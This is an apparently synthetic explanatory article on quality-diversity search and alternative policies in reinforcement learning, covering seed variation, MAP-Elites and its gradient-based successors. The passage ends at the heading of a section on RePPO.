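# Finding alternative solutions in reinforcement learning with quality-diversity search and saddle-point branching

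## Why one training setup can produce different policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a board game or a simulated robot. At each step it observes something about the environment's state, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy, written $\pi$, is the rule it uses to choose actions from observations. In most current work, the policy is a neural network with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Designers choose the environment, the reward and the learning algorithm, but the agent learns the policy through training. The same setup can therefore produce policies that perform the task in quite different ways.

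*Ridge Rider* (Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues, 2020) points out that two very different policies may obtain the same reward on a task while one of them handles disturbances better. Someone who trains once and looks only at the score won't learn that the other policy exists.

### Return, gradient descent and local optima

An episode is one attempt at the task, and the return is the total reward that the policy collects in it. Since both the environment and the policy may involve chance, training aims at the expected return

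$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in an episode, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less when it lies below 1.

To raise the return, programmers usually define a loss, here $L(\theta) = -J(\pi_\theta)$ for a policy with parameters $\theta$, and lower it by gradient descent. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the algorithm repeatedly moves $\theta$ a small step in the opposite direction. The algorithm stops making progress where the gradient is zero. Often this is a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters improves the policy, although a large change might.

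Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* that different local optima in reinforcement learning can be substantially different strategies. Practitioners in much of deep learning care little about which local optimum they reach, because of a popular view that most come very close to the best attainable loss. The paper argues that this view can mislead in reinforcement learning.

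### Two routes round an obstacle

In an invented example, an agent moves through a grid five cells wide and four cells high, with a solid block in the three middle columns of the second and third rows. The agent starts at the left end of the second row, and the goal is at the right end of the same row. Every move gives a reward of −0.5, including a move into the block or the outer edge, which leaves the agent where it was. Reaching the goal adds 13 and ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted. Route A goes over the top of the block in six moves and has a return of 10. Route B goes underneath in eight moves and has a return of 9.

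Before training, the policy chooses among the four directions at random. The fourteen free cells form a ring, and the goal is six cells away over the top and eight cells away underneath, so the agent arrives over the top in 8/14 of episodes (about 57%) and from underneath in the rest. Training then makes the actions that came before good results more likely. If the early successes come from underneath, the agent takes that route more often, visits the top row less and learns less about it. The share of training runs that end on route A can differ from 57%, because it depends on the algorithm, the step size and how long the agent keeps exploring.

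A policy that has settled on route B is stuck there. Suppose it still moves at random in the top row, which it has hardly visited. If it went up from the start, it would wander there for ten moves on average, and five times out of six it would come back to the start and take route B. It would average about 18 moves in total and a return of about 4, compared with the 9 it already gets. Better behaviour in the top row would not help by itself either, because the policy never goes there. The return improves only if both changes happen together, and the gradient at route B does not reflect that improvement.

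*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives a simpler example of the same problem. An agent starts at the left end of a row of cells and has learned always to move left. It never visits the other cells, so the gradient carries no information about them. A small gradient can therefore mean either that the policy is nearly optimal or that it rarely visits the states where it could do better, as *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) explains.

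The trap depends on the training procedure as well as the grid. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that a standard form of gradient ascent on the return converges to an optimal policy when every state has some chance of being the starting state. If episodes in the grid could start in any free cell, training would therefore converge to route A. The proof requires $\gamma$ to be below 1, but A remains the better route when $\gamma$ is just below 1. The proof also assumes exact gradients and a separate set of parameters for each state, so it gives no guarantee for a neural network that learns from sampled episodes.

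### What counts as a different strategy

A strategy is a class of policies that solve a task in the same way under a stated criterion. In the grid, the criterion is which side of the block the agent passes on. Two policies that both take route A therefore follow the same strategy, even if they would behave differently in the bottom row, which neither ever visits.

Comparing policies by their parameters would draw far too many distinctions. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) describes policies that visit the same states and choose the same actions but differ in internal structure, such as which input features they rely on. Comparing movements can also draw too many distinctions. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two chefs in a shared kitchen who walk different paths but both only carry onions,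 which is the same strategy to someone who has to cook alongside them.

### What new seeds show

A training run makes many random choices, including the initial parameters, the actions sampled in each episode, and sometimes the layout of the task. A computer generates these choices from a single number called the seed. *GzDRL* (2026) presents a robot simulator built to be exactly repeatable. On a hovering task, the learning curves of five training runs with the same seed coincided, while those of five runs with different seeds and everything else unchanged spread widely.

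Those curves record scores, but policies can also differ in strategy. The clearest recent case comes from Teiletche and colleagues, who trained pairs of simulated agents to meet at one of four landmarks spaced evenly around a circle. The pair earned a reward of 2 only if both agents reached the same landmark, and all four landmarks were equally good. Each policy learned by playing with a copy of itself, and the runs differed only in their seed. The team ran five experiments of four seeds each and observed every policy for 20 episodes. The most frequent meeting place was West for seven of the twenty policies, South for six, East for four and North for three. Thirteen policies met at the same landmark in every episode, and the other seven divided their episodes between two.

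Groups of four seeds covered an average of 2.8 of the four landmarks. This is roughly what chance would produce, since four independent draws from four equally likely landmarks would cover about 2.7 on average. In one group, all four policies settled on West, which is more surprising, but the chance that at least one of five groups would agree on a landmark is still about 8%. These results are therefore weak evidence for the collapse of diversity that Teiletche and colleagues infer from them. The experiment does show that the seed alone can determine the strategy, and that four seeds will usually miss at least one strategy even when training favours none.

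In a physical task with a single agent, the random seed can affect how well a policy works on a real robot. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm to insert a peg in a hole and saw substantially different behaviours from different seeds. Some policies turned the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but was prone to fail on the real arm, where it required very precise timing. The team therefore trained several seeds and kept the policy that succeeded most often when they added noise to its actions. They do not report how many seeds learned to drop the peg.

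Training runs with different seeds do not always produce policies that differ in important ways. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports an experiment that paired five driving policies, each trained independently by self-play, in every combination. Cars from different runs drove together about as well as cars from the same run. This rules out conflicting conventions among those five policies, but it does not show that they behave identically.

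An average over seeds can hide the fact that runs learned different policies. If half the runs in the grid end on route A and half on route B, the mean return is 9.5, which no run obtains. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), a plot of all 50 seeds of one algorithm on a simulated gene-therapy task showed a dense cluster of low returns and a broad spread of higher ones. The split was visible in that plot because the returns differed. The four landmarks were equally good, so someone had to look at where the agents went to see the split.

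### What new seeds miss

Rerunning has one great merit: whatever turns up is certainly something the setup produces. Its weakness is rare strategies. If a strategy appears in a share $p$ of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ seeds all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a strategy appears in 1% of runs, the probability that 100 seeds all miss it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. With 300 seeds, it is still about 5%. In general, if a strategy appears in a fraction $p$ of runs, it takes roughly $3/p$ seeds to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, so a strategy that appears in one run in a thousand requires about 3,000 runs. These figures apply only if the experimenter would recognise the strategy on seeing it.

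Researchers usually run far fewer seeds than these numbers require. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement-learning post-training, calculates that confirming a gain of two percentage points would take about a hundred seeds per configuration, given the spread it measured between runs, and notes that almost nobody runs that many. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports its main results on ten seeds, which would miss a strategy that appears in 1% of runs about nine times out of ten. On two tasks in its 20-seed trial, the first three runs happened to agree, but the next 17 contradicted them. A small sample can miss even the rough shape of the distribution of outcomes. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) drew 250 samples for each distribution of scores, found that many had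 two peaks or a long tail, and judged that three seeds would be highly unlikely to capture these features.

Rerunning ordinary training can miss the best strategy, as it did in a game called Monster-Hunt. Two agents share a grid with a monster and two apples. Eating an apple earns a reward of 2. An agent that meets the monster alone loses 2, but if both meet it together, each gains 5. Zhou and colleagues restarted ordinary training over 20 iterations and found only policies that eat apples. Their own method pushes each new run away from the strategies already found. In the same number of iterations, it also found pairs that wait together for the monster in a corner or at an edge, and pairs that stay together and chase it, which is the best strategy in the game. Twenty runs are too few to show whether ordinary training never produces the chase or the restarts missed it by chance. A strategy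 that ordinary training produces in 14% of runs would still be absent from twenty independent runs about one time in twenty.

### Three sets of policies

Behind that question lie three sets that are easy to run together. One contains all the policies that perform well, by whatever bar one sets. Another is the reachable set, the policies that a given training procedure produces with more than negligible probability. The last contains the solutions that a particular search returns. Each can lack something that the other two contain, as the grid shows under different assumptions about the bar, the training and the search:

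| Assumptions | Perform well | Reachable | Returned by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bar is 90% of the best return. Training ends on A in 99% of runs and on B in 1%. The search is 100 reruns, all of which end on A. | A and B | A and B | A |
| The bar is 90%. Training always ends on B. The search rewards routes that differ from those already found. | A and B | B | A and B |
| The bar is 95%, so a policy must return at least 9.5. Training ends on either route. The search returns both. | A | A and B | A and B |

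Monster-Hunt fits either of the first two rows. The chase performs well, and the search by Zhou and colleagues returned it, but whether it belongs to the reachable set is still unknown. A long list of good alternatives therefore does not show which policies training would produce. Working that out also requires separate estimates of what remains unseen. Policies in the reachable set are not necessarily good, either. If a training procedure sometimes produces an agent that gets stuck in a corner, that policy is in its reachable set too.

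Methods that deliberately look for alternative solutions fall into two families. Some compare behaviour. They keep an archive of the best solution of each kind, reward policies for acting differently, or require alternatives to be nearly as good as the best solution. Others branch in parameter space. Ridge Rider, for example, starts from a symmetric saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in several directions, and moves copies of the policy along different descent directions.

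## MAP-Elites: keeping the best solution of each kind

MAP-Elites is a search algorithm that sorts solutions into kinds and keeps the best one it finds of each kind. It comes from evolutionary computation. Algorithms in this field make randomly altered copies of existing solutions, test the copies and keep the better ones. They need no gradient, but like gradient descent they can stall on route B in the previous section's grid. Researchers in the field call a problem deceptive when the way to the best solution leads through bad ones.

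### From novelty search to a grid of cells

Novelty search deals with deception by ignoring performance. The user defines a distance between behaviours, and the algorithm favours candidates whose behaviours are far from those of earlier candidates. Kenneth Stanley got the idea from Picbreeder, a platform on which people breed pictures by choosing which ones to mutate. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts that he was breeding variants of an alien face when he noticed that its eyes now looked like car wheels. He soon had a picture of a car, though he had never set out to make one. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley report that novelty search significantly outperformed searching for the objective on a maze and on two-legged walking.

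Searching for novelty alone doesn't reward solutions for being good examples of their kind. But rewarding speed as well reduces diversity, because the kind of creature that most easily becomes fast crowds out the rest. *Evolving A Diversity Of Creatures Through Novelty Search And Local Competition* (2011), also by Lehman and Stanley, therefore lets creatures compete on performance only with others that resemble them. Each creature gets one score for its distance from its 15 nearest neighbours and another for how well it performs relative to them.

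In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) point out that creatures still compete on these relative scores across the whole population. The search therefore concentrates on regions where one creature is far ahead of its neighbours, and its focus keeps shifting in ways that are hard to predict. MAP-Elites replaces the neighbours with a fixed grid, in which a new solution competes only with the solution already in its cell.

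### How the algorithm works

The user chooses a performance measure and a behaviour descriptor, a short vector that summarises what a solution does. Dividing each dimension of the descriptor into intervals gives a grid of cells, and this grid is the archive. The search then runs as follows:

1. Generate some random solutions, test each one and place it by the rule in step 4.
2. Choose a parent from the archive at random, with the same probability for every stored solution.
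3. Make a randomly mutated copy of the parent, run it, and record its performance and its descriptor.
4. Find the cell that matches the descriptor. If the cell is empty or holds a worse solution, store the newcomer there. Otherwise discard the newcomer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

Nobody knows in advance which parameters produce which behaviour, so the search cannot target a particular cell and has to run each candidate to find out which cell it belongs in. This basic version mutates parameters at random, though later variants also use gradients.

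In an invented example, a two-legged robot has five seconds to walk as far as it can. The descriptor is the fraction of that time each foot spends on the ground. Each fraction counts as low (below a third), medium or high (above two thirds), which makes nine cells. The search starts with two random gaits, *a* and *b*, then produces five mutated copies.

| Gait | Parent | Contact (left, right) | Distance | Cell | Result |
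|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | none | 0.5, 0.5 | 10 cm | medium, medium | fills an empty cell |
| *b* | none | 0.9, 0.8 | 4 cm | high, high | fills an empty cell |
| *c* | *a* | 0.6, 0.4 | 14 cm | medium, medium | replaces *a* |
| *d* | *b* | 0.9, 0.5 | 7 cm | high, medium | fills an empty cell |
| *e* | *d* | 0.5, 0.6 | 12 cm | medium, medium | loses to *c* |
| *f* | *c* | 0.2, 0.5 | 3 cm | low, medium | fills an empty cell |
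| *g* | *d* | 0.8, 0.7 | 9 cm | high, high | replaces *b* |

The algorithm discards gait *e*, even though it walks further than any gait in the other cells, because *c* is in the same cell and is better. It keeps gait *f*, which walks only 3 cm, because *f*'s cell was empty. The archive helps with deception by keeping poor solutions like this long enough for them to become parents of good ones. Gait *g* then replaces its own grandparent, which was in a different cell from *g*'s parent.

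The final archive looks like this:

| | Right foot low | Right foot medium | Right foot high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left foot high** | empty | *d*, 7 cm | *g*, 9 cm |
| **Left foot medium** | empty | *c*, 14 cm | empty |
| **Left foot low** | empty | *f*, 3 cm | empty |

Coverage is the share of cells that hold a solution, here 4/9 or 44%. The QD-score (QD stands for quality-diversity) is the sum of the stored performances:

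$$7 + 9 + 14 + 3 = 33.$$

Gait *g* raised the QD-score from 28 to 33 and left coverage unchanged, while *f* raised both. The QD-score makes sense only if no performance is negative. In the grid of the previous section, a policy that wanders for 30 moves before it reaches the goal has a return of −2, so adding it to an archive would lower the QD-score even if it filled an empty cell. Adding a large enough constant to every performance solves this.

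Mouret and Clune use a relative of the QD-score that they call global reliability. For each cell they divide the performance that a run achieved by the best that any run of any algorithm achieved there, and they average the results:

$$G(m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} \frac{m(c)}{M(c)}.$$

Here $m(c)$ is the performance that the run stored in cell $c$, or zero if the cell is empty, $M(c)$ is the best known performance for that cell, and $n$ is the number of cells that at least one run filled. Dividing by $M(c)$ keeps cells where high speeds are easy from dominating the total. Another measure, precision, is the same average over only the cells that the run itself filled.

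### The 2015 experiments

Mouret and Clune describe their paper as a preliminary draft. They posted it because other researchers were already using MAP-Elites, and they intended to redo all the experiments before final publication.

One experiment evolved neural networks to detect whether an eight-pixel image has an object in each half, left and right. Performance was the share of correct answers over all 256 possible images. The descriptor consisted of the network's connection cost and its modularity, the degree to which it divides into separate parts. The experiment compared MAP-Elites with random sampling, novelty search with local competition, and an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that selects for performance alone. To make the comparison fair, the team sorted every candidate tested by the other algorithms into the same grid and kept the best in each cell.

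Over 20 runs per algorithm, MAP-Elites did significantly better on coverage, global reliability, precision and the performance of the single best network ($p < 10^{-7}$). The last result is the most surprising, because the ordinary algorithm searches only for the best network. Mouret and Clune suspect that the task is deceptive. They traced the ancestry of four stored networks and found that their lineages passed through distant parts of the grid, which fits the idea that solutions of one kind serve as stepping stones to another.

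The paper gives conflicting budgets for this experiment: 10,000 evaluations in the main text, but 10,000 rounds of 2,000 evaluations, or about 20 million, in the methods section. The larger number is more plausible because the final grid had 512 × 512 cells, and 10,000 evaluations could have filled at most 4% of them.

The results were more mixed for simulated soft robots made of small cubes of muscle, soft tissue and a stiff material like bone. Performance was the distance covered in ten seconds, and the descriptor recorded how much of the available space the body filled and how much of it was bone. MAP-Elites had significantly higher coverage and reliability than both an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and one that also rewarded diversity. It was not significantly better at finding the fastest robot, and its precision was significantly worse. According to the methods section's settings,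 MAP-Elites had about 1.4 million evaluations for 16,384 cells, or fewer than 90 per cell, whereas the other algorithms used the same number on a few kinds of robot. Only 20 of the 30 planned runs had finished when the draft was written.

The last experiment used a real arm made of three motors and flexible drain pipes. MAP-Elites searched for the greatest height the tip could reach at each of 64 horizontal positions. It found good solutions across the whole range, including a region where random sampling and a systematic grid of joint angles found few. Mouret and Clune consider these data too preliminary for reliable statistics.

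### The six-legged robot

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) had already used such an archive to prepare a walking robot for injuries that its designers could not foresee. Their paper, *Robots that can adapt like animals*, introduced MAP-Elites for this purpose and was published in *Nature* in 2015. The robot has six legs, and 36 numbers determine how its joints swing in a repeating cycle. This policy is very simple because it ignores what the robot observes.

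The descriptor is the share of time each of the robot's six feet touches the ground. The archive divides each share into five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells. Performance is the distance the robot covers in five seconds. The search began with 400 random gaits and tested 40 million in simulation, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer. The finished archive held about 13,000 gaits.

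In a separate comparison, the team gave MAP-Elites and random sampling 20 million evaluations each. These are the medians of eight runs:

| | MAP-Elites | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | 12,968 (83%) | 8,624 (55%) |
| Average speed of stored gaits | 0.22 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Speed of the best gait | 0.40 m/s | 0.21 m/s |

When the real robot is damaged, it treats the stored speeds as predictions. It tries the most promising gait, measures its actual speed, and adjusts the predictions for gaits with similar foot contact. If a gait that relies on the broken leg fails, the predictions for similar gaits fall too, and the robot tries a gait from another part of the archive. It stops when the speed of the best gait it has tried reaches 90% of the highest remaining prediction.

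Cully and colleagues tested the robot with one leg shortened, unpowered or missing, and with two legs missing. A standard hand-designed gait moved the damaged robot at only 0.03 to 0.05 m/s. With the archive, it reached median speeds between 0.17 and 0.24 m/s, typically after eight trials and about a minute. Undamaged, it walked at 0.32 m/s with the archive, compared with 0.24 m/s for the standard gait.

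Most of this success came from the archive rather than from how the trials were chosen. In simulations that removed each leg in turn, the full method reached 0.26 m/s after 17 trials. Picking gaits at random from the archive reached 0.21 m/s. A similar trial-and-error method that searched directly over the 36 parameters, without an archive, reached 0.04 m/s, which means it found no working gait. Results were much the same when the team built the descriptor from six measurements drawn at random from a list of 63.

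### What an empty cell means

One cell in the robot's archive is for gaits in which no foot touches the ground, and the team assumed that nothing could fill it. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes, MAP-Elites found a gait in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows with its feet in the air. The robot has to flip over first, but the simulation excluded the first few tenths of a second to measure only the settled gait. A brief contact would not have mattered anyway, because the grid is coarse. If each foot's share of time on the ground is rounded to the nearest of the five values, a foot can touch the ground for 0.6 of the 5 seconds and still count as zero.

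The same collection describes a robot arm that had to move a box to as many places on a table as possible. Researchers disabled its gripper so that the fingers could not open, and expected the arm only to push the box. MAP-Elites found a way to hit the box that forced the fingers apart, so the arm could grip and carry it.

If the search had missed these solutions, the empty cells would have seemed to confirm what the researchers already believed. Mouret and Clune give two reasons why a cell can stay empty, and the archive looks the same in both cases. Either no solution belongs in the cell, as when physical laws rule out a robot of a certain height and weight, or a solution exists and the search failed to find it.

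The comparison on the six-legged robot shows that a search can miss many cells that are possible to fill. Random sampling left about 7,000 cells empty after 20 million evaluations, and MAP-Elites filled at least 4,300 of them. MAP-Elites itself had filled 10,670 cells after one million evaluations and added about 2,300 more over the next 19 million. These numbers don't establish how many of the remaining 2,700 cells are impossible to fill. The eight runs ended with almost the same count, which suggests that this version of the search was close to its limit, but a different search might fill more cells.

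Coverage can hide the problem, depending on the denominator. Cully and colleagues divide by all the cells in the grid, so impossible cells count against the algorithm. Mouret and Clune divide by the cells that at least one run of any algorithm filled. If all runs of the two-legged example together had filled six cells, the archive above would have a coverage of 67% instead of 44%. This calculation ignores cells that every run missed, so coverage can be 100% no matter how many kinds of solution remain undiscovered. Further runs or a different search method can prove that a cell is fillable by filling it, but proving that a cell must stay empty requires an argument from the physics or the rules of the task.

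### Why one solution per cell can be too few

An archive can also lose an alternative that the search found. In the grid with the block in the middle, suppose the descriptor is the agent's final position. Both routes end at the goal, so they share a cell, and the archive keeps only route A, which has the higher return. If the descriptor is instead the share of moves that the agent makes in the top row, the routes fall in different cells and the archive keeps both.

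The card game Hanabi is a less artificial example. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can tell each other about the cards only through a limited supply of hints, so good teams rely on conventions about what a hint implies. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, used MAP-Elites to build a varied pool of players. Their descriptor measures how often a player gives a hint when it can, and how much it knows about the cards it plays. As they acknowledge, it doesn't record which hint the player gives. Two players with incompatible conventions could therefore fall in the same cell, and the archive would keep whichever scored higher when playing with a copy of itself.

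In a further experiment by Cully and colleagues, the loss sometimes kept a damaged robot arm from completing its task. They built an archive for an arm with eight joints, using the final position of the gripper as the descriptor. Many combinations of joint angles put the gripper in the same place, and the archive kept the one with the most even angles. The arm then had to reach a bin after each of 14 kinds of damage. It succeeded in every run for 12 of them, but in only 60% and 80% of runs for the other two. The joint angles that would have worked were not in the archive, and the team attributes this mainly to the simple descriptor.

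One remedy is to keep several solutions in each cell. Cully and colleagues say this could help, but they kept only one to save computation. Mouret and Clune list it among the variants still to test. Storing several solutions takes more memory and requires a rule for deciding when two differ enough, or the cell may fill with near-copies of the best one.

The alternative is a more detailed descriptor, but this quickly increases the number of cells, leaving fewer evaluations for each. With 40 million evaluations, the six-legged robot's search had about 2,560 per cell. Adding a seventh dimension with five values would have cut that to 512, and using ten values instead of five in each of the original six dimensions would have cut it to 40. Some later methods learn the descriptor from data, but they must also divide a limited number of evaluations among the kinds of solution they distinguish.

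### Lucky solutions

The basic algorithm tests each candidate once and keeps that score. This is risky in reinforcement learning because the return of a single episode depends partly on chance. A new candidate replaces the stored solution in its cell whenever it scores higher, so over time the algorithm selects for lucky episodes as well as good policies.

Suppose a hundred gaits land in the same cell of the two-legged robot's archive. Each covers 10 cm on average, but single measurements follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The highest of a hundred such measurements is about 15 cm on average, and the archive stores that number. A new gait that covers 12 cm on average would need a measurement above 15 cm to replace the stored one, which happens only about 7% of the time. The archive therefore overstates the stored gait's performance and usually rejects the better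 gait.

Chance affects the descriptor as well. A gait that normally has medium contact with the ground may stumble once, register low contact and be placed in an empty cell. Until a higher-scoring solution replaces it, the cell counts toward coverage even though the search has not really found that kind of solution.

The straightforward remedy is to test every candidate several times and use the average. With 16 tests per gait, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 cm and the stored value to about 11.3 cm, and the better gait is accepted about 93% of the time. But the search needs 16 times as many evaluations, so two weeks of computing for the six-legged robot would become 32 weeks.

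Retesting only the solutions in the archive takes fewer evaluations, since the search discards most candidates after one test. But if a retest shows that a solution scored well by luck, the better ones it beat are already gone, unless the cell keeps some in reserve. Retesting the archive just once, at the end of the search, takes even fewer evaluations. A hundred tests for each of 13,000 gaits comes to 1.3 million evaluations, about 3% of the original 40 million. These fresh tests give figures for coverage and the QD-score that aren't inflated by luck, but they can't recover the solutions that the search discarded.

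Repeated tests do not help if the error is the same every time. In the soft-robot experiment, Mouret and Clune noticed a narrow strip of unusually fast designs, all one cube thick, whose speed came from some quirk of the simulator. More runs in the same simulator would have given the same speeds. Detecting such an error requires a different simulator or a real robot, which is why the six-legged robot measures each gait on the ground before choosing one.

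## Quality-diversity search for neural-network policies

MAP-Elites used 40 million tests to fill its archive for the six-legged robot, even though the robot's policy had only 36 parameters. *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Faldor, Chalumeau and colleagues, 2024) evolves neural-network policies with between 19,718 and 50,193 parameters to control simulated robots.

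Random mutation works poorly at this size because a random change to $n$ parameters typically has only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length along the gradient of the return, which is 1/6 for 36 parameters and about 1/224 for 50,000. Larger mutations don't solve the problem, because the rest of the change grows too and tends to break the policy. MAP-Elites also wastes information, since it takes only one performance score and one descriptor from an episode of 1,000 steps and ignores which actions led to which rewards.

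### Policy gradients as mutations

PGA-MAP-Elites (PGA stands for policy-gradient-assisted) uses that information to train a critic. This is a second network, $Q(s,a)$, that estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The algorithm can then work out how to change a policy's parameters $\psi$ so that its actions get higher estimates:

$$\nabla_\psi J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\psi \pi_\psi(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\psi(s)}\big].$$

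Each round starts with parents from the archive. Half of the offspring come from ordinary random variation, and the other half are copies of parents, each moved several steps along this gradient. The algorithm runs all the offspring, places them in the archive by the usual rule, and adds every time step of their episodes to a replay buffer. The critic trains on samples from this buffer.

In practice, the algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimating returns. According to *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022), it also trains a "greedy" policy to compute the critics' targets. It therefore stores the archive, the replay buffer, both critics and the greedy policy. *Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) reports that this combination produced high-performing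 networks where MAP-Elites with mutation alone failed.

### Critics that know the target behaviour

An ordinary critic estimates return without regard to the descriptor, so following its gradient can reduce diversity. Faldor and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot that is rewarded for saving energy and whose descriptor is its final position. The policy with the highest return stands still. Gradient steps therefore tend to produce offspring that travel less, while filling the archive requires policies that reach distant places.

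Their algorithm, DCRL-MAP-Elites (DCRL stands for descriptor-conditioned reinforcement learning), gives the critic a target descriptor $d'$ as an extra input. During training, it multiplies the reward by the similarity between the target and the descriptor $d$ that the episode actually produced:

$$S(d,d') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d-d'\rVert}{L}\right).$$

An episode that misses its target by a distance $L$ keeps 37% of its reward, and one that misses by $3L$ keeps 5%. When the algorithm improves a stored policy, it sets the target to that policy's own descriptor, so the gradient pushes the policy towards using less energy while still reaching the same place.

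The algorithm also trains an actor, a single policy that takes both the state and a target descriptor as inputs. Once the target is fixed, its contribution to the network's first layer is constant, so the algorithm can add it to that layer's biases. The resulting policy takes only the state as input and is the same size as those in the archive. In each round, the algorithm tests 64 of these policies, along with 64 gradient offspring and 128 mutated offspring.

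DCRL-MAP-Elites matched or beat PGA-MAP-Elites and the other baselines on QD-score and coverage in seven tasks, with 20 runs per task and a million evaluations per run. In three of the tasks, the robot should reach many positions. These results support the team's explanation only indirectly, because they did not measure how far the gradient offspring travelled. PGA-MAP-Elites found the fastest single policy on two of the running tasks, which fits the idea that an ordinary critic concentrates on the overall optimum.

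In *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to weaken the pull differently. They give each candidate its own critic, its own replay data and a mask that switches off part of its network. Because the critics learn from different experience, their gradients can point in different directions.

### Searching for improvements to the archive

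*Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (2019) introduces CMA-ME, which keeps the archive but replaces undirected mutation with several adaptive searches called emitters. Each emitter draws candidates from a normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(m,C)$. The mean $m$ is the centre of the search, and the covariance matrix $C$ determines how far each parameter varies and which parameters vary together. After testing a batch, the emitter ranks the candidates and updates $m$ and $C$ to favour the highest-ranked ones. The algorithm stores these distributions as well as the archive.

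An emitter can rank candidates by performance alone, but an "improvement" emitter ranks them by what they add to the archive. Papers describe this rule differently. *Illuminating Mario Scenes in the Latent Space of a Generative Adversarial Network* (2020) ranks all candidates that fill empty cells above those that improve occupied ones. *Multi-Emitter MAP-Elites* (2020) ranks all candidates on a single score, which is the full performance for an empty cell and the gain for an occupied one. In the two-legged example, gait *f* filled an empty cell with a performance of 3 cm and gait *g* improved its cell by 5 cm, so *f* ranks higher under the Mario rule but lower under the single score.

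For a network with 50,000 parameters, $C$ has 2.5 billion entries. Differentiable quality-diversity avoids this by searching over a few coefficients instead. As Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, define it, the problem is one where both the performance $f$ and the descriptor $b$ have gradients. From a current solution $\theta$, algorithms such as CMA-MEGA make offspring of the form

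$$\theta' = \theta + c_0\nabla f(\theta) + \sum_{j=1}^{d} c_j\nabla b_j(\theta).$$

CMA-MEGA stores the archive, the current solution and a distribution over the coefficients $c$, which it updates towards the coefficients that improved the archive most. A four-legged robot whose descriptor is the contact of each foot needs only five coefficients, one for the objective and one for each foot, however large its network. Most reinforcement learning simulators provide no gradients. Faldor and colleagues describe a version of CMA-MEGA that estimates the descriptor gradients by testing many perturbed copies of a policy, which requires extra episodes.

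### Soft Quality-Diversity: a score without cells

All these methods still store solutions in cells, which become too numerous when the descriptor is long. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis replace the grid with a continuous score. A solution with quality $f_n$ and descriptor $b_n$ gets full credit at its own point in behaviour space and less credit further away. The value of a population at any point $b$ is the largest credit there, and the Soft QD Score adds up these values over the whole space:

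$$v(b) = \max_n f_n \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert b-b_n\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad S = \int v(b)\,db.$$

The exponential is the kernel, and its width $\sigma$ determines how far credit spreads. With a wide kernel, adding a solution close to an equally good one raises the score only a little. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the score approaches the ordinary QD-score on a very fine grid, apart from a constant factor.

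The integral is hard to maximise directly, so the paper derives a lower bound. The largest of several numbers is at least their sum minus the smaller number in each pair, and the smaller of two numbers is at most the square root of their product. Applying both facts at every point and integrating gives, up to a constant,

$$\tilde S = \sum_n f_n - \sum_{i<j}\sqrt{f_i f_j}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert b_i-b_j\rVert^2}{\ell^2}\right), \qquad \ell^2 = 8\sigma^2.$$

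For two solutions of quality 10 with $\ell=1$, the bound is 10 if they behave identically, as if there were only one. It rises to 16.3 at a distance of 1 and 19.8 at a distance of 2. The penalty is small for poor solutions, so they can improve before they spread out.

The resulting algorithm, SQUAD, stores only a fixed-size population and updates its members by gradient ascent on this bound. On a task of rebuilding a picture from coloured circles, its solutions had a mean quality of 83.4, against 74.8 for CMA-MAEGA, a differentiable method with an archive. They were also more varied by one measure but covered slightly fewer cells of a common grid (5.7% against 5.9%). SQUAD needs exact gradients of both quality and behaviour, so it does not apply directly to most reinforcement learning.

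### RePPO: repulsion as a reward

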